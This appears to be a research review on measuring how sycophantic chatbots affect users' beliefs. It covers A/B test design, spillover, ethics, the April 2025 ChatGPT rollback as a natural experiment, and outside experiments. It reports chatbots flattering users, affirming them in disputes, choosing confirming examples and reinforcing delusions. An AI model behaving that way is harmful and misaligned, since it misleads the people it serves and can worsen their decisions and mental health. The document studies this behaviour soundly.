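OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test would need about 2.35 million users per arm to detect a 10 percent increase in that rate, to 0.077 percent.

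| Outcome | Effect to detect | People measured per arm | Users per arm, at 2 percent survey response | Both arms as a share of 910 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | 0.2 standard deviations | 392 | 19,600 | 0.004% |
| Survey answer | 0.028 standard deviations | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Survey answer | 0.01 standard deviations | 156,800 | 7,840,000 | 1.7% |
| Sign of illness in logs | from 0.07% to 0.077% | 2,350,000 | 2,350,000 | 0.5% |

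Even the largest of these tests would involve less than 2 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, so a lack of users can't explain why OpenAI hasn't published one. A chatbot with 10 million users would have too few for the 0.01 test.

Academic experiments usually fall near the top of the table. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes an experiment with 2,246 French Facebook users, designed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Kalla had 3,160 participants in three arms. If the arms were equal in size, the smallest detectable difference between any two would be about 0.12 standard deviations by the formula, several times the effect of the covert chatbot.

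A survey before the test improves these odds, because the analysis can then adjust for differences between people that existed from the start. If the correlation between first and last answers is r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the 20,000 respondents become about 10,200. Nyhan and colleagues could detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations on hostility between supporters of opposing parties, while the basic formula gives 0.037 for arms of that size. The improvement probably comes mostly from adjusting for people's earlier answers and other traits.

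Errors in reading the logs make a real effect harder to detect. If half the people the developer flags for psychosis or mania are false alarms, and false alarms are equally common under both policies, a true rise of 10 percent looks like 5 percent, and the developer needs about 9.2 million users per arm. The agreeable policy may also encourage people to confide more, which would increase the number of flagged conversations even if nobody became ill.

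### What can spoil the result

A large sample does not remove the bias that arises when a policy affects which users answer the survey. Suppose neither policy changes users' confidence, and in both arms half the users rate their confidence at 80 and half at 40, for an average of 60. In the candid arm, 60 percent of each group answers the last survey. In the agreeable arm, the doubtful users find the chatbot irritating and only 50 percent of them answer. The average among respondents in that arm is 61.8, so the developer measures a false gain of 1.8 points. The standard deviation of these answers is 20, so the false effect is 0.09 standard deviations, more than three times the size the test was designed to find.

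People who leave long studies tend to differ from those who stay. In *Mental health, personality, and cross-addictions as predictors of social media addiction*, 968 people answered the first survey, but only 276 completed all three yearly waves. Those who left had higher social media addiction scores at the start, so the study lost many of the people most relevant to its question. A test of chatbots could lose its heaviest users in the same way. A test that recruits people inside the product may also start with too many heavy users. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments overrepresent very active users.

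To reduce the bias from missing answers, the developer can email its surveys, so that people who have quit the chatbot can still respond. It can also give more weight to respondents who resemble those who left, and calculate how far the result could change under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used both statistical methods and still found that the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders. These calculations are useful only if most people who take the first survey also take the last. Nyhan and colleagues got at least one post-election survey from 82.6 percent of eligible participants.

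The survey questions may also change beliefs. Someone asked how sure they are about opening a café may go back and check the rent. If the question lowers confidence equally in both arms, the difference between them is unaffected. But if it makes people resist the chatbot's praise, the test will understate the policy's effect on users who never see a survey. The developer can check for this by skipping the first survey for a random half of each arm and comparing the policy's effect with and without that survey. Detecting a survey influence as large as the policy's effect takes four times as many respondents as detecting the policy's effect itself.

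Detecting harm to a few people, which an average can hide, also takes a large sample. If the agreeable policy shifts the beliefs of one user in 100 by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged, the average effect is 0.01, and the developer needs 156,800 respondents per arm. If it could identify the vulnerable users in advance, it would need only 16 of them per arm. Nobody has a reliable way to do that, but the developer can choose plausible groups before the test, such as heavy users or people who say they are lonely. It can also report how many people became much more confident, as well as the average change. Testing many groups again raises the risk of chance findings. Nyhan and colleagues registered 272 subgroup comparisons and found none that was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

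The product also changes during a test that runs for months. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model several times in the second half of 2025, and a six-month test begun that summer would have spanned all those changes. Sigerson and colleagues note that long experiments often measure the effect of a sequence of treatments instead of a single one. An algorithm that learns from new data can change even when nobody edits it.

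The developer can keep both arms on an old model, but then participants miss improvements, and the result may describe a product that no longer exists. Updating the model in both arms while keeping the difference between their system prompts is more practical. The same instruction might make a new model more sycophantic than it made the last one, so the developer would have to keep scoring replies for sycophancy throughout the test.

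### Influence that spreads between users

All of this assumes that the chatbot affects only the person using it. But users talk to each other. If the agreeable chatbot convinces someone that cafés are a safe investment, that person may convince a friend in the control arm.

Suppose people's average confidence in their plans is 50 when nobody has the agreeable chatbot. Using it adds 6 points. Having friends who use it adds up to 4 more points, in proportion to the share who do.

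Everyone on the agreeable policy, compared with no one: 60 − 50 = 10 points.

Half of users on it, compared with the other half: 58 − 52 = 6 points.

Both groups in the test have moved, so the difference between them leaves out the 4 points that come from friends. A smaller test would leave them out too. If the developer gives the agreeable policy to only 1 percent of users, the control group hardly changes, but the treated users have almost no treated friends.

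Spillover of this kind can be larger than the direct effect. Jones and colleagues estimate that Facebook's 2012 banner directly led about 90,000 people to vote and led another 180,000 to vote through their close friends. The effect through friends was about 67 percent of the total, compared with about 80 percent in a similar experiment in 2010. The estimates are imprecise, and the banner invited people to tell their friends that they had voted, whereas a private chatbot conversation includes no such invitation.

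False beliefs may also spread less easily than true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to write mock social media posts after an AI had argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguing against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while arguing for it had little. Spillover from an agreeable chatbot could therefore be much smaller than it was for voting, but nobody has measured it.

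A developer can capture some of this spillover by assigning whole groups of people to the same policy. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) proposed dividing a social network into clusters of closely connected people and randomly assigning each cluster to a policy. In simulations, *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) found that this removed 87 to 89 percent of the error that spillover caused when each user was assigned separately.

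Facebook has used this method. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a new reply button for Stories, the short-lived posts people share with friends. Viewers who got the button sent about 24 percent fewer emoji replies. The ordinary test showed no clear change in the replies that creators received, because each creator heard from viewers with and without the button. When Facebook assigned whole clusters instead, creators in the treated clusters received 6.4 percent fewer. This was probably still an underestimate, because only about 40 percent of interactions took place within clusters.

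Spillover can also make an effect look too large. When Facebook gave more prominence to job listings without applicants, the user-level test showed a 71.8 percent rise in applications to those listings. A test that assigned treatment by commuting zone, an area in which people live and work, showed a 49.7 percent rise. The user-level test overstated the effect because applications from treated users left fewer listings without applicants for the control group.

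Randomizing regions instead of individual users makes the estimate less precise. In the jobs experiment, the margin of error was ±17.8 percentage points with commuting zones and ±5.1 with individual users. People in the same area resemble each other, so each extra respondent adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per region and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 100 respondents per region and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3. At that factor, the test for an effect of 0.028 needs about 60,000 respondents per arm, spread over 600 regions, and three million invitations.

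The regions also have to be comparable. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (Fatemi and Zheleva, 2020) shows that randomizing clusters can leave the treatment and control groups with different kinds of users, and proposes matching similar clusters before assigning them. A chatbot developer would probably have to use regions as its clusters, since it knows much less than Facebook about who is friends with whom.

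Influence that travels through books, newspapers or the internet crosses regional boundaries. If journalists who use the agreeable chatbot become less critical of business fads, their articles will affect readers in every region, including those whose own chatbot is candid. Because this influence reaches every control group, an A/B test cannot measure it, however many people take part.

### Would such a test be ethical?

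The test gives some people a policy that the developer suspects is harmful. If the agreeable policy raises the share of people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week from 0.07 to 0.077 percent, an arm of 2.35 million people would include about 165 more such people. Releasing the policy untested to 910 million users would add about 64,000. The test is therefore easy to defend as an alternative to an untested launch, but much harder to defend if the developer could keep the more candid policy.

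One solution is to test a reduction in the suspected harm. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content people saw rather than increasing it. A developer whose current chatbot is fairly agreeable can test a more candid version against it, so that nobody receives more flattery than before. But the effects may not be symmetrical, as the Facebook researchers acknowledge. Three months of candor may not undo the effects of a year of praise, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the praise was harmless. The developer also can't rule out that candor has harms of its own, such as discouraging people who had good plans.

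Participants should also agree to take part in the test itself, not just accept the terms of service. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a discontinued University of Zurich experiment in which AI agents covertly tried to persuade Reddit users. The experiment drew public criticism as unauthorized and unethical. Participants in the Facebook study, by contrast, gave informed consent and could withdraw while it was running, and an independent ethics board approved the project.

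Telling participants exactly what the test is about could make them wary of flattery. The developer could instead tell them that the chatbot may be more or less agreeable than usual for six months, without saying which version they have, and explain the rest afterward. Asking for consent also limits exposure, because only the 20,000 people per arm who agree and complete the first survey need to receive a test policy, rather than all of the million people invited. But those who agree may be less vulnerable than other users, and 20,000 people per arm are far too few to study rare harms.

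Consent is hardest to reconcile with assignment by region, because measuring spillover properly means changing the chatbot for nearly everyone in a region, including people who ignored the invitation to take part. The case for testing only a more candid policy is especially strong here.

When the test ends, the developer should tell participants which policy they were given and correct any false beliefs it may have encouraged. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of an AI that had promoted conspiracy theories. Those participants had discussed only one theory, however, and the effects of months of praise may be harder to correct. A correction also comes too late for participants who have already acted on a false belief, for example by signing a lease on a café.

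The test therefore needs a rule for stopping early. Nyhan and colleagues borrowed one from clinical trials and would have ended the intervention before the election if it had changed certain measures of personal welfare much more than expected. For a chatbot, an independent board could review signs of distress in each arm every few weeks. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5 percent threshold, the risk is about 14 percent. The board may reasonably accept that, because a false alarm would only end the test early.

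Such a rule protects people only from large harms. After a tenth of the planned sample, or 235,000 users per arm, the board would expect about 165 people under the candid policy to show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the agreeable policy doubled the rate, its arm would have about 330, and the board would notice at once. If it raised the rate by a tenth, its arm would have about 181. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the test would continue.

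## What outsiders can learn from a rollback

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot randomly assign ChatGPT's users to two versions, but they can watch what happens when the company changes nearly everyone's chatbot on a known date. This can serve as a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes what people receive for reasons unrelated to them. The withdrawal of HH looks promising at first because, within about a day, hundreds of millions of people got a somewhat less flattering chatbot that they had not chosen.

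### Estimating an effect from a date

The simplest approach is to compare the average outcome before and after the change, but this misleads if the outcome was already rising or falling. An interrupted time series allows for an existing trend. The researcher fits one line to the days before the change and lets the line shift and tilt afterward:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome on day t, T is the day of the change, Dₜ is 0 before that day and 1 from then on, and eₜ is random variation. β₁ is the slope before the change, β₂ is the immediate jump in level, and β₃ is the change in slope.

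Suppose a researcher surveys a fresh sample of users every day about their confidence in their plans, on a scale from 0 to 100. The daily average starts at 60 and rises by 0.05 points a day, reaching 65 on day 100, when the developer withdraws a flattering version. The average drops at once to 63 and then falls by 0.03 points a day. The level has changed by −2 points and the slope by −0.08 points a day. After another 30 days the average is 62.1, while the old trend would have taken it to 66.5, so the estimated effect is −4.4 points. Comparing the overall averages before and after the withdrawal would have missed this effect, because both are about 62.5.

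The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. Random assignment would make both assumptions unnecessary. Without it, a researcher can look for a comparison group whose answers should not jump on the same day, such as users of another chatbot. The estimate is also more credible if the outcome shifts when the developer releases a version and shifts back when the developer withdraws it, because any other explanation would have to account for both changes.

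### Why April 2025 is a poor natural experiment

The dates of HH's release and rollback are known, but HH was in ChatGPT for only a few days. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and changed the system prompt late on Sunday, so users had HH with its original prompt for about three days. Three daily averages are too few to estimate a reliable slope, and two of those days fell on a weekend, when people probably use ChatGPT less for work.

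The prompt change also means that the withdrawal did not restore exactly what users had before the launch. Users went from GG to HH, then to HH with instructions against flattery, and finally to GG with an adjusted prompt. Outsiders had trouble separating these changes even at the time, and some blamed the prompt for flattery that OpenAI traced to training.

News coverage could have changed users' behavior, too. Willison (2025) wrote on April 30 that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. Someone who reads that ChatGPT flatters everyone may discount its praise even if the model stays the same, and may also test it with silly ideas. In an interrupted time series, both reactions would look like effects of the model change. Users of a rival chatbot would be an imperfect comparison group, because they would see fewer of these stories or care less about them.

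Complaints are an especially poor measure of the withdrawal's effect, because they helped cause it. A company is most likely to act when criticism is near its peak, after which criticism tends to subside anyway. The launch does not have this problem, since OpenAI did not time it in response to a surge of complaints about HH.

Finally, the replacement was also sycophantic. Suppose that, compared with a candid chatbot, GG raises users' confidence in their plans by 4 points and HH raises it by 6. A perfect study of the rollback would find a drop of 2 points and miss the other 4. It might find no drop at all, because people may keep believing in a plan after the praise stops. A null result would therefore not show that HH had no effect on its users' beliefs.

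### The gap between free and paying users

OpenAI switched nearly everyone at about the same time, but free users were back on GG some hours before the last paying users.

Free and paying users differ in many ways, so a researcher should not compare them directly. The usual solution is to compare how much each group changed:

effect of the rollback = (change among free users) − (change among paying users).

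If news coverage made both groups equally wary of flattery, subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove that effect. The researcher would have to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rollback.

Outsiders could hardly use this comparison, because the gap lasted only 12 hours. The r/ChatGPT forum on Reddit, the largest public source of users' comments, had a median of 107 usable posts a day between late 2022 and late 2025, or about 54 in 12 hours. Even at the 700 posts a day it had in the week of GPT-5's release, 12 hours would yield only 350. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 784 people, split evenly between the groups. Users also seldom mention which plan they are on.

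OpenAI could learn more than outsiders by using its own logs to count flattering replies in each group and check whether users' next messages differed. But a few hours is too short for the gradual effects of praise to appear, so even OpenAI could learn little from this gap about lasting changes in belief.

### What users wrote after model changes

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is easier to study than the April rollback because the new model remained in use for months. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied an interrupted time series analysis to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with romantic AI companions. Most of these people use ChatGPT. The researchers collected 41,867 posts and comments, sorted the discussions by topic, and used a dictionary of word ratings to score how pleasant the language was (valence) and how much control it conveyed (dominance).

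Sentiment changed relatively little right after the release, but its trend reversed. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and began to fall by 0.00033. Dominance went from rising by 0.00004 a day to falling by 0.00015. At those rates, valence would be about 0.05 below its old trend after 100 days, on the dictionary's scale of 0 to 1. Posts reacting to model changes became more common by 0.85 standard deviations, while posts sharing creative work became less common by 0.69 or 0.76 (the paper gives both figures).

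These results fit the distress that members described in interviews, but the researchers cannot attribute the new trend to GPT-5's manner alone. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it released GPT-5, restored it for subscribers soon after, and in September began automatically sending some sensitive conversations to other models. The way the posts were sampled may also have contributed to the trend. Reddit limits how many posts a researcher can retrieve at once, so the team combined the forum's highest-rated posts with its newest ones, then added more posts by the users it had found. If the older posts in the sample were mostly popular and the recent ones more ordinary, the tone could appear to decline even if members felt no different.

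Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied a much broader forum. They had software identify recurring topics in 137,154 posts by 89,346 people and tracked each topic's share of daily posts. Their model lets a topic's trend bend at any of 12 major product releases:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, t − τⱼ),

where τⱼ is the date of release j and γⱼ is the change in slope from that date. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for therapy both began to rise after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers describe this as a simplified interrupted time series and make no formal causal claims.

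The April 2025 rollback appears in the study's longer list of events but is not one of the 12 dates on which a trend can change slope. The nearest of those dates is April 16, when OpenAI released two reasoning models. The analysis would probably have missed HH anyway, because it allows changes in slope but not sudden jumps, and it averages each topic over 30 days. If HH had raised a topic's share of posts by 12 percentage points for five days, the 30-day average would have risen by only 2 points.

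Posts about attachment peaked that month at 3.8 percent of the total, up from 0.6 percent in January 2023. Posts about naming ChatGPT and about whether it is conscious also peaked, as did posts that contained long poetic passages it had apparently written. The rollback may not have caused the decline that followed, because GG had been in use since late March and monthly figures don't show whether the decline began before or after April 29. Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring method that raises an alert when the overall mix of posts has changed. When applied to the old data, it raises an alert on April 18, a week before HH arrived. OpenAI's new image generator, released in March, may explain that alert better than flattery does, because one of the new topics was requests for personalized images.

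Forum posts are also unrepresentative of ordinary use. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27 percent of posts complained about the new model or about lost conversations, and at least 30 percent of those complaints involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. OpenAI's own researchers had estimated that 1.9 percent of messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues. Dai and colleagues see this gap as some evidence of how much the change affected people. The gap may also exist because people attached to a chatbot are quicker to post when they lose it.

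*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by subject, by the reason given for keeping GPT-4o, and by what the writer wanted. Users objected to losing the model, to how it had changed while still in service, and to how OpenAI managed its replacement. The posts are good evidence of what members of the #keep4o movement valued, but they can't show how the change affected users in general, because people who were indifferent or preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. They also don't provide a useful baseline, since they begin only six days before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o.

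Complaints about sycophancy relate a little more directly to what users believe. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT for the second half of 2025. They estimated that about 0.26 percent of users worried that flattery gives people an inflated view of themselves. The estimate doesn't measure how many people's self-image changed. Users' comparisons of versions are also unreliable. One person recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April and became too agreeable after May, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

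These studies measured the tone of posts, the topics people chose and the complaints they made, mostly among people who cared enough about ChatGPT to write about it in public. None measured whether ChatGPT changed ordinary users' beliefs. A café owner who has wrongly become confident in a business plan has no reason to complain and may never post.

### Versions that no longer exist

Outsiders cannot randomly assign volunteers to HH or GG because they no longer have access to HH. OpenAI released HH only in ChatGPT, never through the API (the interface that lets outside developers send messages to a model from their own software), and HH became unavailable when the rollback ended.

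GG was accessible for longer. According to Wu, OpenAI announced in March 2025 that developers could use the version then in ChatGPT under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", and that it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated model. A dated model, or snapshot, stays fixed, while the version called "latest" can change. OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, and Wu found no dated snapshot of GPT-4o more recent than the one from November 20, 2024, four months before GG. A researcher who tests that snapshot learns how GPT-4o behaved before the two updates most associated with flattery.

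Even while a version is available, the API may not reproduce what ChatGPT's users see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through the API, using the same 14 opening messages in each case. In the resulting 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, another model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand, and two people graded every reply for four kinds of bad behavior, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four kinds of good behavior, including pushing back and suggesting outside help.

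GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. Yet OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. The automatic switching introduced in September may partly explain the differences. When the team ran its tests in October, ChatGPT could pass a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o, so some of the replies graded as GPT-4o's may have come from a different model.

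The date of a test mattered even more. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good through the API. In October, the same 14 conversation openings gave about the opposite ratio, while GPT-4o hardly changed. An AI grader scored both sets of conversations. That fall, OpenAI was revising how GPT-5 responded to people in distress, which could explain the reversal, but the model's name in the API stayed the same.

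The audit is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader the team used. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o still showed three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5 more than five months after OpenAI withdrew HH. This supports the view that the April rollback left much of the flattery in place, although OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again in the meantime.

### Making a rollback informative

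Developers could make future rollbacks much more useful to outsiders, in some cases with little effort. They could start with release notes that give the hours a rollout began and ended, the share of users on each plan who had the new version, and the date of every change to the system prompt. Researchers could then avoid treating two changes as one.

A developer could also archive each version it withdraws, along with its system prompt, and let approved researchers run it. The researchers could ask HH and GG for an opinion on the same café plan, or repeat the belief test with volunteers years later. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend an API that reproduces the chat product as faithfully as possible. An archive that leaves out ChatGPT's automatic switching or its memory of past conversations would have the same weakness as today's API. Access would need limits, because a version withdrawn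 for encouraging delusions could still harm volunteers.

A staggered withdrawal would provide the comparison group that the April rollback lacked. The developer would move users back in a random order and publish the schedule, so that chance determined who had which version on any given day. OpenAI needed about 24 hours for the April rollback, and randomizing the order within that day would not have deliberately prolonged anyone's exposure. But a day is too short to study lasting beliefs, and stretching a rollback over weeks would be hard to defend for a version that the company considers harmful. Planned retirements are more suitable. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o in February 2026, and could have used that time to withdraw it from randomly chosen groups.

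Donated conversation logs would show which replies each person received, so researchers would not have to rely on what people post or remember. Donors are not a random sample, and their messages reveal beliefs only indirectly, so researchers should also survey them regularly, starting before anyone knows that a rollback is coming. If a few thousand ChatGPT users had been donating logs and answering surveys in the spring of 2025, researchers could have compared the beliefs of people who discussed their plans with HH that weekend with those of similar people who happened not to open ChatGPT. The two groups might still have differed in ways the earlier surveys missed.

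## What outside experiments found about agreeable chatbots

Outsiders can build their own chatbot, recruit people to use it, and randomly vary how agreeable it is, though they cannot choose which version of ChatGPT its users get. These experiments have produced results that seem to conflict. In several, agreeable chatbots made people surer of themselves or kept them from finding the right answer. In one of the broadest, a chatbot that clearly favored people's first inclinations still moved them away from those inclinations.

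### What outsiders can randomize

A researcher typically pays to use a developer's model through its API, writes a different system prompt for each experimental group, and connects the model to a web page. Participants often come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and software randomly assigns each person to a group. Because every group uses the same model, any systematic difference in what people think afterward comes from the system prompts.

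Making a chatbot less agreeable can take more work than making it more agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o in every condition. One prompt was enough to make it sycophantic, but the neutral version needed a second step that removed validating language from each reply, because the model tends to affirm people even when not told to.

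Outside researchers have some advantages over a developer because they can question every participant before and after the conversation and can give one group no chatbot. An A/B test normally has no such group, so it cannot show whether either version leaves people better informed than they would have been without a chatbot.

A live test is better in most other ways. In outside experiments, paid participants often discuss a topic the researcher chose, usually only once. One rule-guessing experiment took the median participant 5.4 minutes and paid $1.10. The longest experiments have run for three to eight weeks. Samples range from 24 people to about 4,000, whereas a developer can enroll hundreds of thousands. Outsiders also test instructions they wrote themselves rather than the behavior policy the developer deployed.

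The main experiments on sycophancy used purpose-built chatbots. A browser extension could bring an experiment closer to ordinary use. With users' consent, it could rewrite the replies shown on ChatGPT's website or attach an instruction to each message they send. But if it rewrote replies, ChatGPT would continue the conversation from its original reply, not the one the user saw.

### When agreement distorts judgment

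People often ask chatbots about quarrels, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's members had ruled against the writer in every case. In 51 percent of cases, on average, the models told the writer they were not at fault.

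The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either affirmed their behavior or agreed with the forum's verdict. On a seven-point scale, those who read the affirming reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. Cheng and colleagues published a version in *Science* (2026) that reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

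The second experiment is more relevant to ordinary use, because participants knew their own conflict and already had a view of it. The researchers also checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. But they compared it with a chatbot that was less agreeable than those products and had no group without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap arose because the sycophantic chatbot made people more self-righteous rather than because the other made them humbler. It also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they later did.

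*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

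In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, other researchers had some participants talk to an AI instructed to reinforce their existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. These conversations did not detectably strengthen those views. An AI instructed to weaken participants' views made them less confident, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. People may already know the arguments for their own side, which would leave an agreeable chatbot with little to add.

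A chatbot that agrees with people can also hide evidence from them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot then gave them two more examples, one at a time, and they guessed again after each. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

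Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20. There are 1,000 ways to pick three even numbers in order, allowing repeats, but only 8 of them go up by two each time. If someone believes that a chatbot draws its examples at random from the true rule, then

new odds = old odds × (1/8) ÷ (1/1,000) = old odds × 125

whenever they see an example such as 8-10-12. A person who began by giving the two rules even odds would favor the wrong one by 125 to 1 after one such example and by 15,625 to 1 after two. They have reasoned correctly from a false assumption, because the chatbot actually chose the examples to fit their guess. A random draw such as 14-4-10 would have ruled out the narrow rule at once.

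The experiment varied how the chatbot chose its examples. When it showed random even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points as people saw their guesses fail. When it chose examples to confirm a participant's guess, 8.4 percent found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Participants did about as badly with an ordinary GPT-5.1 that had no instructions about which examples to choose; 5.9 percent found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot was told to praise participants enthusiastically but given no instructions about examples, 11.8 percent found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

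The confidence comparison is less reliable than the comparison of discovery rates because 16.1 percent of people in the random-example group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. The task also suits the researchers' argument unusually well. Confirming examples are misleading here because the typical guess is narrower than the truth, which will not be the case for every belief people bring to a chatbot.

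In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the experiment that scored accuracy and confidence together, 24 students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs, once with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and once with a chatbot that corrected them. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4 percent of their interactions with the endorsing chatbot, compared with 3 percent with the correcting one, and their programs performed significantly worse. The sample is tiny, and few commercial chatbots would endorse errors so consistently, but the gap is large.

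The effects of repeated use seem milder. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions with it about personal matters, mostly situations where uncritical support could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 standard deviations lower), but they did not spend less time with other people.

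The researchers think this is partly because people compare the chatbot with their friends. The closer it comes to making people feel as understood as their friends do, the less satisfying those friends may seem. But participants with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, no less intellectually humble, and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. The last result differs from that of Rathje and colleagues, who used political conversations and a chatbot that pushed back. The group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys, and the questions on social satisfaction came in between, so the study does not show whether people with a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot.

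### An agreeable adviser can still inform

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a much wider range of problems. Each participant did ten of 30 tasks, which included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary model, or a chat with a model whose instructions made it more sycophantic, before making their decision.

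The ordinary model was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63 percent more arguments for that leaning than against it. Yet chatting with it reduced polarization, which the researchers define as the gap between the average choices of people who first leaned up and people who first leaned down. The gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, which would be 5.5 points if answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25.

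The model significantly narrowed the gap in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened it in one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3 percent had expected the chat to push people further apart.

The more sycophantic model was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favored the user's leaning, and it narrowed the gap between people less than the ordinary model did. But it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat at all.

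Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the model's replies outweighed the flattery. In an invented example of how this could happen, someone considering a café has thought of four reasons to open it and one reason not to, so 80 percent favor the plan. If a biased chatbot adds five reasons in favor and three against, the share in favor falls to 9 out of 13, or about 69 percent, even though most of the chatbot's reasons supported the plan. The share falls further if the person had already thought of most of the chatbot's supporting reasons.

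Results on accuracy support this explanation. In tasks with a right answer, people who talked to the ordinary model were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate and 0.14 more confident. Greater confidence is not a sign of harm when people are also right more often. In tasks without a right answer, confidence rose by a similar amount, but the researchers cannot tell whether people decided better, because a choice further from someone's first leaning is not necessarily a better one.

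People may defend their conduct in a quarrel, or a business plan they have dreamed of for years, much more stubbornly than their first impression of an economics problem they have just read. The experiment found no significant difference between moral and practical tasks, but none of the tasks involved a participant's own marriage or savings.

### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppose people planning to open a café rate their confidence at 60 out of 100 without consulting a chatbot, 57 after talking to an ordinary one, 59 after a flattering one, and 48 after a blunt one. A researcher who compares the flattering chatbot with the blunt one will correctly report that flattery raises confidence by 11 points, while another who compares the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot will correctly report that AI advice lowers confidence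 by 3.

Cheng et al. and Rathje et al. found clear effects when they compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disagreed or withheld support. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje et al. found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. Ibrahim et al. ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people in conflict scenarios. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one.

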